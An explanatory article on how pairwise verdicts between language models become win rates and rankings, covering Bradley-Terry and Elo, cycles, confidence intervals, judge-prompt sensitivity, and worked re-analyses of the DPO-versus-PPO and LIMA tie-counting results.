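# Ties, rater disagreement and uncertainty in pairwise comparisons of language models

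## How verdicts on pairs of answers become a claim that one model is better

In a pairwise comparison of language models, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and gives a verdict, either that one is better or that they tie. Researchers use this method for tasks that have no answer key, such as summaries, advice and open conversation. The rater may be a person or a judge model, which is a language model instructed to compare the answers. Researchers combine many verdicts into a win rate, which is the share of verdicts that a model wins, or into a ranking of many models.

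Much of the research on alignment methods, the training procedures meant to make a model follow instructions and preferences, relies on comparisons of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains the main methods in plain terms. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict, word by word, good answers to example prompts. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a model so that its answers score higher with a reward model, a second network trained on people's verdicts to score any answer. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

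A claim that DPO beats PPO usually means that some rater preferred the answers of one DPO-trained model to those of one PPO-trained model often enough to matter. How often is enough is a statistical question, and the methods for answering it are decades old.

### From prompt to claim

Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, turns users' verdicts into model ratings. A user types a query, two anonymous models answer it, the user picks the better answer or declares a draw, and the site adjusts both models' ratings, as Tang, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025). Laboratory evaluations follow the same steps with more control over each, and people make choices at every step.

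The choice of prompts can determine which model is judged better. Suppose model A wins 80 per cent of its verdicts against model B on coding prompts and 30 per cent on writing prompts. A's overall win rate is 55 per cent if the two kinds are equally common, but 40 per cent if only one prompt in five is about coding, in which case B would be judged the better model.

Chance then enters when the models answer, because a language model normally draws each word at random from among the likely ones. *evalci* (2026), the paper behind a software library for evaluation statistics, opens with the point that one model's scores from two evaluations can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Lambert reports that during the development of the Olmo 3 models, scores on AlpacaEval 3, a benchmark that uses a judge model, varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.24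 points.

The evaluator picks the raters, writes their instructions and decides which answer they see first. That order can change the verdict. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judge models compare three models' answers, pair by pair, in both orders. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, swapping the order reversed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96 per cent of prompts. GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger judge, was far more consistent.

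Raters also disagree with one another. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Matching on 70 of 100 pairs is 70 per cent agreement. Two raters tossing coins would agree on about half the pairs, so many researchers prefer a figure corrected for chance. How the evaluator combines conflicting verdicts can change the result a great deal. Suppose five people judge each of 100 pairs, and on every pair three prefer A and two prefer B. A's win rate can correctly be reported as 60 per cent, by pooling all 500 verdicts, or as 100 per cent, by first taking a majority vote on each pair.

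An evaluator must also decide whether to drop ties, split them or count them as successes for one side. The claim "A is better" then replaces "This judge preferred A in 55 per cent of these pairs", leaving out the judge, the prompts and the counting rule.

### One strength per model

A win rate is enough for two models. For three or more, evaluators want a single scale, and most of them use the Bradley-Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. It gives each competitor one positive number, its strength, and makes the odds of winning equal to the ratio of the two strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

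P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

The formula covers decisive verdicts, meaning wins and losses; it has no place for a tie, though extensions with a tie parameter exist.

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that would have made the observed verdicts most probable. Take 100 verdicts between A and B, of which A wins 60, and 100 between B and C, of which B wins 60. For any strengths a, b and c, the probability of that particular run of results is the likelihood:

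(a/(a+b))⁶⁰ × (b/(a+b))⁴⁰ × (b/(b+c))⁶⁰ × (c/(b+c))⁴⁰

The likelihood peaks where a/b = 60/40 = 1.5 and b/c = 1.5. Nobody has compared A with C, but the fitted model implies odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A should beat C in 2.25/3.25 of verdicts, or 69 per cent. With dozens of models and uneven numbers of verdicts, this shortcut isn't available, so a computer maximises the logarithm of the likelihood. This is an ordinary logistic regression, which *SciArena* (2025), an arena for questions about scientific literature, uses to rank its models.

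Only the ratios between strengths matter, because doubling every strength leaves every prediction unchanged. Leaderboards usually print strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess ratings and on which a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. An Elo gap is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so odds of 1.5 are about 70 points and odds of 2.25 about 141. The starting level is a convention. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), for example, centres its scale on 1,500, and a rating of 1,570 there is meaningful only relative to other ratings.

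Some training methods use the same formula. Lambert's standard reward model learns by maximising the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred answer beats the rejected one, and the usual derivation of DPO also starts from that formula. Researchers who train models this way and then rank them with Bradley-Terry make the same assumptions in both training and ranking.

### Elo updates and the order of matches

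"Elo" also names the older procedure that first produced such ratings, one game at a time. Before a match, each side has an expected score, which is its Bradley-Terry win probability written in ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

After the match, the rating moves towards the result:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that chess conventionally uses K = 16 for experienced players and K = 32 for novices.

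If two models start with equal Elo ratings and each beats the other once, the model that won last finishes ahead. For example, if both start at 1,000 with K = 32, each has an expected score of 0.5, so a win lifts the first model to 1,016 and drops the second to 984. The first model's expected score in the rematch is 0.546, so a loss lowers its rating by 32 × 0.546 = 17.5 points, to about 998.5. If it had lost first and won second, it would have finished near 1,001.5.

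Three points is a small difference, but running more matches does not remove the effect. Between evenly matched models at K = 32, each new match shrinks the contribution of earlier ones to the rating gap by about 9 per cent, so a result loses half its weight after about seven matches. A rating computed from 1,000 verdicts mostly reflects the last few dozen. Giving recent results more weight makes sense for chess players, whose form changes, but a fixed language model does not change between matches.

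Boubdir and colleagues used simulation to measure how much the order of matches affects ratings. They generated 1,000 match results at a set win probability, then reshuffled them into as many as 10,000 different orders and recomputed the ratings each time. The ratings were stable when one model won at least 60 per cent of matches, but near 50 per cent a single order could rank the weaker model first. Averaging the ratings over 100 orders fixed this problem. At K = 16, the reported standard errors of these averages are around 3 points, which implies that ratings from single orders have a standard deviation of roughly 30 points. Human verdicts on two versions of Dolly, an open model, split 51 to 49, and the resulting ratings were just as volatile.

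A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the verdicts at once, so their order doesn't affect the ranking. For that reason, *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) adds a Bradley-Terry ranking to its Elo ranking, and SciArena used Bradley-Terry from the start. Published "Elo ratings" may come from either method, so readers should check which one was used.

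### Transitivity and cycles

Giving each model a single strength is a strong assumption, because one number can't represent a model that is better at code and worse at letters, except as an average over the evaluator's prompts. It also forces the results to be transitive, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Ameli and colleagues state the probabilistic version that holds under Bradley-Terry. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates.

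Suppose somebody does compare A with C, and C wins 60 to 40. Now A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is a cycle. Each language model has 100 wins and 100 losses, so the best-fitting strengths are equal and the fitted ranking is a three-way tie. These strengths predict a 50 per cent win rate in each pair, although the observed result was 60 to 40 in all three.

The problem gets worse when the pairs have unequal numbers of verdicts. If the 60 per cent rates stay the same but there are 1,000 verdicts on A against B and 100 on each of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last. If the 1,000 verdicts are on B against C instead, B comes first. The order of the matches doesn't affect a Bradley-Terry fit, but when preferences run in a circle, the evaluator can pick the winner by choosing which pair to collect more verdicts on.

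Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. If one rater ranks three models A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox about majority voting, and it can arise whenever an evaluation pools raters, or kinds of prompt, that produce different rankings.

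Xu and colleagues looked for cycles in judge models' verdicts on the AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models were non-transitive on about 8.5 per cent of prompts when all three were close in strength, and on about 4 to 6 per cent when at least one was clearly stronger or weaker than its neighbour in the ranking. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 21 to 23 per cent of prompts, however close the models were. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all prompts, using both answer orders, they found no cycles among 20 models.

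That is reassuring about cycles, but the gaps between models still did not add up as Bradley-Terry assumes. GPT-4-Turbo won 50 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, which won 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus. It won 72 per cent, a discrepancy of about 33 Elo points. When a benchmark scores every model by its win rate against one fixed baseline, such discrepancies can make the ranking depend on the choice of baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20 per cent of models kept the same rank throughout. Both judges are old now and the study used one set of prompts, so the percentages will not carry over to current judges. The dependence on the baseline follows from the arithmetic, though, and could recur with any judge whose gaps do not add up.

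A judge can be unreliable even if its verdicts contain no cycles. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a judge that shuffles the candidates at random and then answers every comparison according to that order. Its verdicts contain no cycles, but its next ranking will be completely different. They tested three judge models on deciding who should get emergency housing or be seen first in a hospital. The Llama model was the most consistent within a run, while the Qwen model's rankings were the most repeatable across runs.

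### How many verdicts it takes

Even with one strength per model and no cycles, a finite sample gives a win rate that differs from the true one. If n independent decisive verdicts produce a win rate p, the typical size of the difference is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, Miller (2024) urges evaluators to report the standard error (SE) next to every score. The 95 per cent confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. Over repeated samples, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 per cent of the time.

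A won 60 of its 100 comparisons against B, which gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points and an interval from 50.4 to 69.6 per cent. This corresponds to an Elo lead of between 3 and 144 points. The prediction that A beats C 69 per cent of the time is subject to the errors in both comparisons, and its interval runs from about 56 to 80 per cent.

Smaller differences need far more data, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many verdicts. To separate 52 per cent from 50, the interval must extend no more than 2 points either side of the observed rate, and solving 1.96 × √(0.25/n) = 0.02 gives n = 2,401. But with that many verdicts, a model whose true rate is 52 per cent will show an observed rate below 52 in half of all experiments, and the interval will then include 50. An evaluator who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference needs about 4,900 verdicts.

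| True win rate | Elo gap | Verdicts for an interval that just excludes 50% | Verdicts for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 9,600 | 20,000 |
| 52% | 14 | 2,400 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 380 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 96 | 190 |

These figures are for two models compared directly. When each model is compared with a common baseline, both win rates carry error, and the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large if the errors are independent. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from a 50% one then takes about 4,800 verdicts per model. Miller points out that the same prompts tend to be hard for all models, so an analyst can reduce this error by working with the difference on each prompt instead of the two averages. A correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores cancels the factor of √2.

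Bradley-Terry ratings have no standard-error formula as short as the one for a proportion, so evaluators often use the bootstrap. They draw n verdicts at random with replacement from the n they have, so some verdicts appear more than once and others not at all. They refit the ratings on this sample and repeat the procedure many times. The interval for each model is the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of its refitted ratings. SciArena uses 100 resamples, which is on the low side because each end of the interval then depends on the two or three most extreme refits. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average and keeps it for complicated estimators and sampling schemes.

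Both the formula and the simple bootstrap assume that verdicts are independent, but verdicts that share a prompt or a rater are not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions when several items derive from the same question.

### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts for the variation included in its sampling model. For the formula above, that is the random variation in which prompts were sampled and which answers the models produced. Factors the evaluator held fixed add nothing to the interval's width.

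Whether the prompts count as fixed depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the population is wider because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population. The same distinction applies directly to win rates. A formula can account for the chance involved in drawing 800 prompts from a population, but not for drawing them from the wrong population.

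These comparisons also hold the training run fixed. Someone who compares one model trained with DPO to one trained with PPO has a sample of one from each method, however many verdicts they collect. Lambert notes that random seeds can have meaningful effects on the final model, and that developers run several and keep the best. An interval around the win rate describes only those two models and gives no information about how another pair trained with the same methods would compare.

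The usual calculation of uncertainty also leaves out how much results vary with the choice of judge model and the wording of its prompt. Messing (2026) examined this variation in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In applications to safety and ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected intervals were two to three times as wide. With Chatbot Arena data, Messing also found that the usual 95 per cent interval captured the true value less often as the number of verdicts grew.

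Collecting more verdicts can make an interval less trustworthy, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that the win rate varies across reasonable wordings of the judge's instructions with a standard deviation of about 2 points, and that the evaluator uses one wording throughout. With 2,400 verdicts, the interval extends 2 points either side of the estimate and contains the average over all reasonable wordings about 63 per cent of the time. With 10,000 verdicts, it extends only 1 point either side and contains that average about 37 per cent of the time. The extra verdicts give a more precise estimate of the win rate under one wording, but the interval still leaves out the variation between wordings. Messing recommends estimating that missing variation in a small pilot study before the main one, which means paying for several judges or several wordings when a single one would have produced a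 tidier result.

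## DPO against PPO on Reddit summaries: a result that depends on the judge's instructions

Rewording the judge's instructions can change which model wins. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, compared summaries of Reddit posts by a DPO model and a PPO model. GPT-4 slightly preferred PPO's summaries under one set of instructions and DPO's under another. Human volunteers preferred DPO's by a wider margin.

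The study is dated. Both methods started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and the judge was a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Preference tuning is now one of three kinds of post-training that Lambert describes, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks where software can check the answer. But Rafailov and colleagues published enough detail for a reader to count the same verdicts in several ways.

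### The task and the volunteers

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Rafailov and colleagues took a GPT-J model that could already write such summaries and trained it on people's preferences between pairs of summaries, once with DPO and once with PPO. In the main test, GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's about 57 per cent. Those are odds of 1.56 and 1.33, so a Bradley-Terry model predicts that DPO would win 54 per cent of direct comparisons with PPO.

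To check whether GPT-4 could fairly stand in for human judges, the researchers recruited 25 volunteers: Stanford students, recent graduates and visitors, mostly in computer science. They assigned each volunteer 25 pairs to judge, and assigned two volunteers to each of the 150 pairs comparing DPO with PPO. One volunteer's answers are missing from the analysis, which left 275 verdicts. The researchers then dropped the ties, about 1 per cent of the total, leaving 272. Counting each tie as half a win instead would move the result by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

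The sampling temperature matters much more. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. The volunteers read DPO summaries written at 0.25 and PPO summaries written at 0, which was PPO's best setting according to GPT-4. They also compared PPO at temperature 1 with the same PPO model at 0, and the version at 1 won only 17 per cent of the time, a far bigger gap than the one between the two training methods. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO much less sensitive to temperature, so DPO would probably have won easily if both models had been tested at 1.

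The table shows how often each competitor beat PPO at temperature 0, and how often the raters agreed with one another.

| | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with the simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with the concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, volunteers | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Agreement, simple prompt with volunteers | 70% | 77% | 86% |
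| Agreement, concise prompt with volunteers | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between volunteers | 65% | – | 87% |

### How wide the intervals are

Rafailov and colleagues gave no intervals for these win rates. If the 272 human verdicts were independent, the standard error would be 3.0 points and the 95 per cent interval would run from 52 to 64 per cent. GPT-4's sample is effectively smaller, because asking it about the same pair twice adds little information. With one verdict on each of 150 pairs, its interval is 39 to 55 per cent under the simple prompt and 46 to 62 per cent under the concise one, and both intervals include 50 per cent.

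The human verdicts are not independent, though. Two volunteers who read the same pair agreed 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 51 per cent expected if each picked DPO at random 58 per cent of the time. A second verdict on the same pair therefore adds less information than the first. Accounting for this widens the interval only slightly, to between 51 and 65 per cent.

Verdicts from the same volunteer may be a bigger problem. Some people like a short summary and others want every detail, so each volunteer has a personal rate of choosing DPO. Giving the same volunteers more pairs would measure their personal rates more precisely, but wouldn't reduce the error that comes from having so few people. At 25 verdicts each, the 275 verdicts came from 11 people if every volunteer judged only one match-up. If personal rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 11 people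 has a standard error of 3 points from the choice of people alone, which is as large as the total standard error from the simple formula. With both kinds of clustering included, the interval is roughly 49 to 67 per cent.

A spread of about 8 points between volunteers is enough to bring the lower limit down to 50. A spread of that size would be hard to spot in the data, because one person's rate over 25 pairs already varies by about 10 points by chance. Rafailov and colleagues didn't report totals per volunteer, so readers can't tell whether the human result holds after this correction. If the volunteers judged a mixture of match-ups, more people contributed to the DPO result and the correction would be smaller.

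DPO looks better if an evaluator counts the pairs on which the two volunteers disagreed as ties. They must have disagreed on about 35 per cent of the pairs that both judged, so DPO would win about 40 per cent of those judged by both and lose 25 per cent. Among the pairs on which they agreed, DPO's win rate is 62 per cent.

Each of the following reports would accurately describe the same study. "Draws" here means only that the interval includes 50, which does not show that the models are equal.

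| What the evaluator reports | DPO's win rate | 95% interval | DPO... |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt, no interval | 47% | – | loses |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 39–55% | draws |
| GPT-4, concise prompt, no interval | 54% | – | wins |
| GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 46–62% | draws |
| Volunteers, verdicts treated as independent | 58% | 52–64% | wins |
| Volunteers, personal rates varying by 10 points | 58% | 49–67% | draws |
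| Pairs on which two volunteers agreed | 62% | 52–73% | wins |

According to the abstract of a workshop version, DPO "matches or exceeds" earlier methods at improving summaries. That wording fits the evidence better than simply saying that DPO wins.

### Was the concise prompt the better judge?

With the simple prompt, Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the most important points in the post. The concise prompt added that the summary should leave out unimportant details, and that a good summary is precise and concise. They tried this second wording because, under the first, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. This was an early example of the length bias now familiar in judge models. They used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones.

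The win rates support the choice of the concise prompt. Across the three match-ups, GPT-4's win rates differed from the volunteers' by 11, 16 and 4 points with the simple prompt, and by 4, 11 and 5 with the concise one. For DPO against PPO, the simple prompt's 11-point gap is more than chance would easily produce, since GPT-4 and the volunteers judged the same pairs. The concise prompt's 4-point gap is well within chance. The concise prompt also still gave DPO a lower win rate than the volunteers did, which counts in favour of choosing it.

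On individual verdicts in the DPO match-up, however, GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers 70 per cent of the time under the simple prompt and 67 per cent under the concise one. Across all three match-ups, agreement was about one percentage point higher under the simple prompt. Both differences are too small to show that the simple prompt is better, but there is no sign that the concise prompt made GPT-4 judge more like a person.

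A judge's win rate can move closer to the human win rate without its individual verdicts matching the human ones more often. Under the simple prompt, GPT-4 disagreed with the volunteers 30 per cent of the time, and its win rate for DPO was 11 points too low. If both figures describe the same set of verdicts, GPT-4 chose PPO when the volunteer chose DPO in about 20.5 per cent of cases, and the reverse in about 9.5 per cent. Under the concise prompt, the same calculation gives 18.5 and 14.5 per cent. The new wording therefore removed 2 points of error against DPO and added 5 points of error in its favour. Most of the improvement in the win rate came from errors cancelling out, which might not happen with another pair of models.

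The volunteers also answered the question from the simple prompt, and their survey did not mention concision. Adding concision to GPT-4's instructions was a reasonable way to correct a known bias, but it means that GPT-4 and the volunteers had different instructions when their totals were closest.

The wording may not have caused the whole shift from 47 to 54 per cent. On 150 pairs, 7 points is a net change of 10 or 11 verdicts. That would be unlikely to happen by chance if GPT-4 changed its verdict on fewer than about 29 pairs in all, but chance could explain it if GPT-4 changed 40 or 50. Rafailov and colleagues report only the totals, not how many verdicts changed.

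*β-DPO* (2024), which proposes a variant of DPO, used the simple prompt for its summarisation test instead of the concise one. Its win rates for DPO therefore can't be compared with those in the original DPO paper, even though both papers used GPT-4 as the judge.

### Later comparisons

PPO did better in most later studies. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), however, DPO ranked above PPO when a reward model scored them on HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The paper's comparison of DPO with P3O, the new method it proposes, also depended on the judge. DPO won 49.5 per cent of comparisons according to the reward model but 45.4 per cent according to GPT-4.

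Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Meta's open model Llama 2 7B on the same dialogue data with both DPO and PPO. GPT-4 then compared the two models' answers to 100 queries. It judged each pair in both orders and had to choose a winner each time. If the two verdicts conflicted, the researchers recorded a tie. PPO won 42 pairs, DPO won 30 and 28 were ties. These ties count the pairs where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers, rather than pairs it judged equally good.

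If each tie counts as half a win, PPO's win rate is 56 per cent, with an interval of 48 to 64. Dropping the ties raises the win rate to 58 per cent but leaves only 72 verdicts, so the interval widens to between 47 and 70. Xu, Fu and colleagues gave no intervals, but both of these include 50 per cent.

Xu, Fu and colleagues also had four people rate each pair, and PPO won 45 per cent, tied 26 and lost 29. Counting each tie as half a win gives PPO 58 per cent, the same figure that Stanford's volunteers gave DPO. The researchers do not explain how they got these percentages from four verdicts per pair. If there were 100 pairs with one combined verdict each, the interval runs from just under 50 to 66 per cent. If the percentages pool 400 separate verdicts, the usual formula gives 54 to 62 per cent, which is too narrow because verdicts on the same pair are not independent. PPO's lead shrank to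 38 per cent wins and 33 per cent losses against iterative DPO, which trains on fresh answers from its own model, scored by a reward model.

Their most lopsided results come from programming, where test cases rather than raters determine whether an answer is right. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the PPO model solved 22.4 per cent of the test set, a model with supervised fine-tuning alone solved 15.2 per cent, iterative DPO 3.2 per cent and plain DPO none. Sampling error could not account for such a large gap. But the DPO model was producing meaningless code by the end of training, so the test compared a successful training run with a failed one.

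PPO could also fail. On the introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, a model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone solved 38.6 per cent when allowed five attempts at each. Baseline PPO, which used small batches, solved 18 per cent, and an evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that PPO makes a programming model worse. With three changes to the training recipe, including much larger batches, PPO solved 44.4 per cent.

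Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, controlled the training data more tightly. They trained Tülu 2 13B, a model built on Llama 2, with each method on the same five preference datasets and tested the results on 11 benchmarks in six categories. PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points and by 0.7 overall. They reported that the difference was significant at the 5 per cent level in a paired t-test, but gave no interval. If the five average differences are treated as the sample, the test gives a p-value of about 0.04 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 1.3 points.

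PPO's advantage in this study may be real, but it is small and depends on which abilities are included in the average. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Without coding, its overall lead falls to 0.2 points. Its 2.3-point lead in safety comes almost entirely from one dataset, votes collected by Chatbot Arena in 2023. On that dataset, the DPO model scored 67.3 for safety and the PPO model scored 79.4. On three of the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe. Without the safety score, DPO leads on the Arena dataset by 0.9 points.

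Ivison and colleagues also report two scores for what they describe as the same PPO setup: 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in a test of training speed. That half-point difference is most of the average gap between DPO and PPO.

Recent work has begun to measure how much results vary between training runs. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) compares plain DPO and PPO with modified versions of both on three models, and repeats each training run with three random seeds. The researchers chose settings and checkpoints on separate prompts, without looking at the AlpacaEval scores they reported. Their charts show one standard deviation either side of the mean, which readers can easily mistake for a confidence interval. With three runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean is about 2.5 times as wide. Single runs can differ by more than the gaps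 that Ivison and colleagues found. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), five runs of plain DPO on a small model had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on a test of school mathematics.

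## LIMA and GDPval: counting ties as successes

Only about 1 per cent of the human verdicts in the DPO summarisation test were ties, so how they were counted hardly mattered. In other evaluations a fifth or a quarter of the verdicts are ties, and the counting rule can change which model ranks higher. Two well-known evaluations, LIMA and GDPval, count ties as successes in their headline results. LIMA, a 2023 study from Meta and three universities, tested a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. GDPval, from OpenAI, compares language models' work with that of professionals.

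### Five ways to score a tie

Let w, t and l be the shares of verdicts that a model wins, ties and loses. Suppose models A and B each face the same opponent on 100 prompts. A wins 45, ties 45 and loses 10. B wins 70, loses 30 and never ties.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins only | w | 45% | 70% | B |
| Wins plus ties | w + t | 90% | 70% | A |
| Half-win rule | w + t/2 | 67.5% | 70% | B |
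| Decisive verdicts only | w/(w + l) | 82% | 70% | A |
| Net wins | w − l | +35 | +40 | B |

Net wins and the half-win rule always produce the same order, because w − l equals twice the half-win rate, minus one. Three of the rules differ only in whether they count a tie as nothing, half a win or a whole win. In this example, A leads if a tie counts for more than five-ninths of a win, and B leads if it counts for less.

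Confidence intervals don't solve this problem. If the verdicts are independent, B's 25-point lead when only wins count has a standard error of 6.8 points, and A's 20-point lead when ties count too has a standard error of 5.5 points. Each lead is more than three and a half times its standard error, so an evaluator could report either model as the clear winner.

In a direct comparison of two models, the half-win rule, decisive verdicts and net wins all favour the model that won more often. Counting wins only, or wins plus ties, can still mislead. If each model wins 30 verdicts and they tie on 40, each scores 30 per cent on wins only and 70 per cent on wins plus ties, although they are level.

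Alignment papers use several of these rules. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the half-win rule and averages the result over both answer orders. *LIMIT* (2023), a study of fine-tuning on small datasets, discards ties.

### Standard errors and the sign test

Under the half-win rule each verdict scores 1, ½ or 0. The average score is w + t/2 and the average squared score is w + t/4, so the variance of a single verdict is

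w + t/4 − (w + t/2)²

The standard error is the square root of this variance divided by n. For a half-win rate m, the variance also equals m(1 − m) − t/4. The usual formula for a proportion leaves out the t/4 term, so its interval is too wide when there are ties. Model A's standard error is 3.3 points, but the usual formula gives 4.7.

The sign test discards ties. It takes the W wins and L losses that remain and calculates how often W + L tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven. For large samples, a good approximation is to compare

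z = (W − L)/√(W + L)

with 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level.

The argument for dropping ties is that they favour neither model, so they don't help decide which is better. Keeping them as half-wins doesn't strengthen the evidence. If the two models are equally likely to win, the variance of a verdict is (w + l)/4, and dividing the half-win lead by its standard error gives the same z as dropping the ties. Splitting the ties evenly between the models and treating them as ordinary wins and losses gives a smaller z, (W − L)/√n, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

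The argument against dropping ties is that they show how much the difference between models matters. Suppose a model wins 10 verdicts, loses 2 and ties 988. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.04 and the decisive win rate is 83 per cent, but a user would notice a difference on only about one prompt in eighty. The half-win rate of 50.4 per cent describes that user's experience much better. Ties can also hide which model raters prefer. If raters choose "tie" whenever their preference is slight, and most of those preferences favour one model, the sign test discards that evidence. Reporting the shares of wins, ties and losses lets readers apply whichever rule suits their question.

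### LIMA's human study

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied how much of a model's quality comes from pretraining and how much from later alignment. They fine-tuned LLaMa 65B, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. They compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 test prompts. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer and another model's in random order, without model names, and could choose either one or decide that neither was significantly better.

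The abstract reports that LIMA's answers were equivalent to or preferred over GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, Google's Bard's in 58 per cent, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in 65 per cent. All three figures are wins plus ties. The paper also gives the shares separately, so the results under the other rules can be calculated. The intervals assume one independent verdict per prompt.

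| LIMA against | GPT-4 | Claude | Bard | DaVinci003 | Alpaca 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins / ties / losses (%) | 18 / 25 / 57 | 24 / 22 / 54 | 33 / 25 / 42 | 44 / 21 / 35 | 53 / 21 / 26 |
| Wins only | 18% | 24% | 33% | 44% | 53% |
| Wins plus ties | 43% | 46% | 58% | 65% | 74% |
| Half-win rule | 30.5% | 35% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| 95% interval, half-win rule | 26.1–34.9% | 30.3–39.7% | 40.6–50.4% | 49.5–59.5% | 58.7–68.3% |
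| Decisive verdicts only | 24% | 31% | 44% | 56% | 67% |
| Net wins | −39 | −30 | −9 | +9 | +27 |
| Opponent's wins plus ties | 82% | 76% | 67% | 56% | 47% |

The 43 per cent is correct, but it can suggest that LIMA nearly matched GPT-4. By the same measure, GPT-4 was equivalent or preferred to LIMA in 82 per cent of cases, and it won outright more than three times as often. The 58 per cent against Bard is even easier to misread as a victory for LIMA, because Bard won more often than LIMA did. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that people typically preferred GPT-4, Claude and Bard to LIMA.

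"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" also states that LIMA "outperforms" DaVinci003. LIMA won about 132 verdicts and lost about 105, but the sign test gives a p-value of about 0.09, and the interval with ties counted as half-wins just includes 50 per cent. No counts consistent with the rounded published shares give a p-value below 0.05. The human verdicts are therefore compatible with a small lead for LIMA or with none.

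With GPT-4 as the judge, following the same instructions, LIMA had a much bigger lead over DaVinci003, with 54 per cent wins, 23 per cent ties and 23 per cent losses, so it comes out ahead however ties are counted. GPT-4's verdicts also contain a small reversal like the one in the example above. LIMA won 14 per cent of its comparisons with Claude and 19 per cent of those with GPT-4, so Claude is the tougher opponent if only wins count. When ties are counted as well, LIMA scored 37 per cent against Claude and 34 per cent against GPT-4, so GPT-4 is tougher. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

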